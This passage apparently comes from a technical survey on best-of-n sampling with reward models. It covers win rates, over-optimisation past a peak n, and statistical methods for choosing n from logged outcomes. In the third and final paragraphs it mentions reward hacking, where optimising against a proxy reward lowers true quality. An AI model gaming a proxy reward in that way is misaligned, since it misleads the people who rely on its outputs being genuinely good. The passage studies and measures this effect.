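Gui and colleagues ran tests with n = 8 on dialogue and summarisation, using a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b as the base policy. An existing reward model both ranked the candidates and judged the results. In the dialogue test, their model trained to imitate best-of-8 won about 85% of the time, compared with 8/9, or 88.9%, for ideal best-of-8. Because the same reward model did both jobs, selection errors can't explain the gap. The test is evidence that a trained model can come close to best-of-n, but it doesn't measure how well the reward model matches human preferences.

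WebGPT is the more realistic test because people judged the responses. Its best-of-64 responses had a 68% win rate, which under the normal model corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the reward model's scores and the quality people perceived, or agreement between the reward model and people on 59% of pairs. These estimates are rough because the same win rate at a single n could come from a weak selector whose win rate is still rising or a better one whose win rate has passed its peak.

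Researchers call the decline after the peak *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. An early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), related true reward to the KL divergence from the base policy for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as Aminian and colleagues recount.

Schweisthal and colleagues show the decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems from three language models and used one reward model as the selector. The average score of the selected response kept rising with n, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. On right-or-wrong tasks the win rate follows accuracy, so it peaked at the same n. With a perfect selector, accuracy would equal pass@n, which never falls as n grows.

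### Choosing n from data

The selector's score doesn't show where the peak is, so a developer has to measure outcomes. The direct way is to run best-of-n for several values of n and have people judge each set of winners. Schweisthal and colleagues instead use an existing log with one response and one observed outcome per prompt. They draw extra samples from the base policy to estimate the logged response's percentile u under the selector. Best-of-n would make that response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so they weight its outcome by this factor when averaging, with a correction for repeated responses.

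The same log and extra samples can be used for every n. If the outcome is whether the response beat a fresh draw, the weighted average estimates the win rate.

The estimates become noisy for large n because a few high-scoring responses receive most of the weight. By a standard approximation, a weighted log of 1,000 outcomes is as informative as 1,000 × (2n − 1)/n² direct tests of best-of-n, which is about 234 for best-of-8 but only 31 for best-of-64. To reduce the noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts outcomes. Their confidence intervals remain valid for large logs even if the model's predictions are wrong.

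They propose two rules for choosing n. The first takes the n with the highest estimated outcome. It can pick a harmful n by chance, especially among the large values, where the estimates are least reliable. The second computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate n's improvement over a single sample and takes the n with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it uses n = 1. The bounds account for the search over many values, so with a large enough log the chosen n is very unlikely to do worse than a single sample.

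*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also tunes n, but its method needs the true reward of every candidate, which is expensive to obtain when people supply the judgements.
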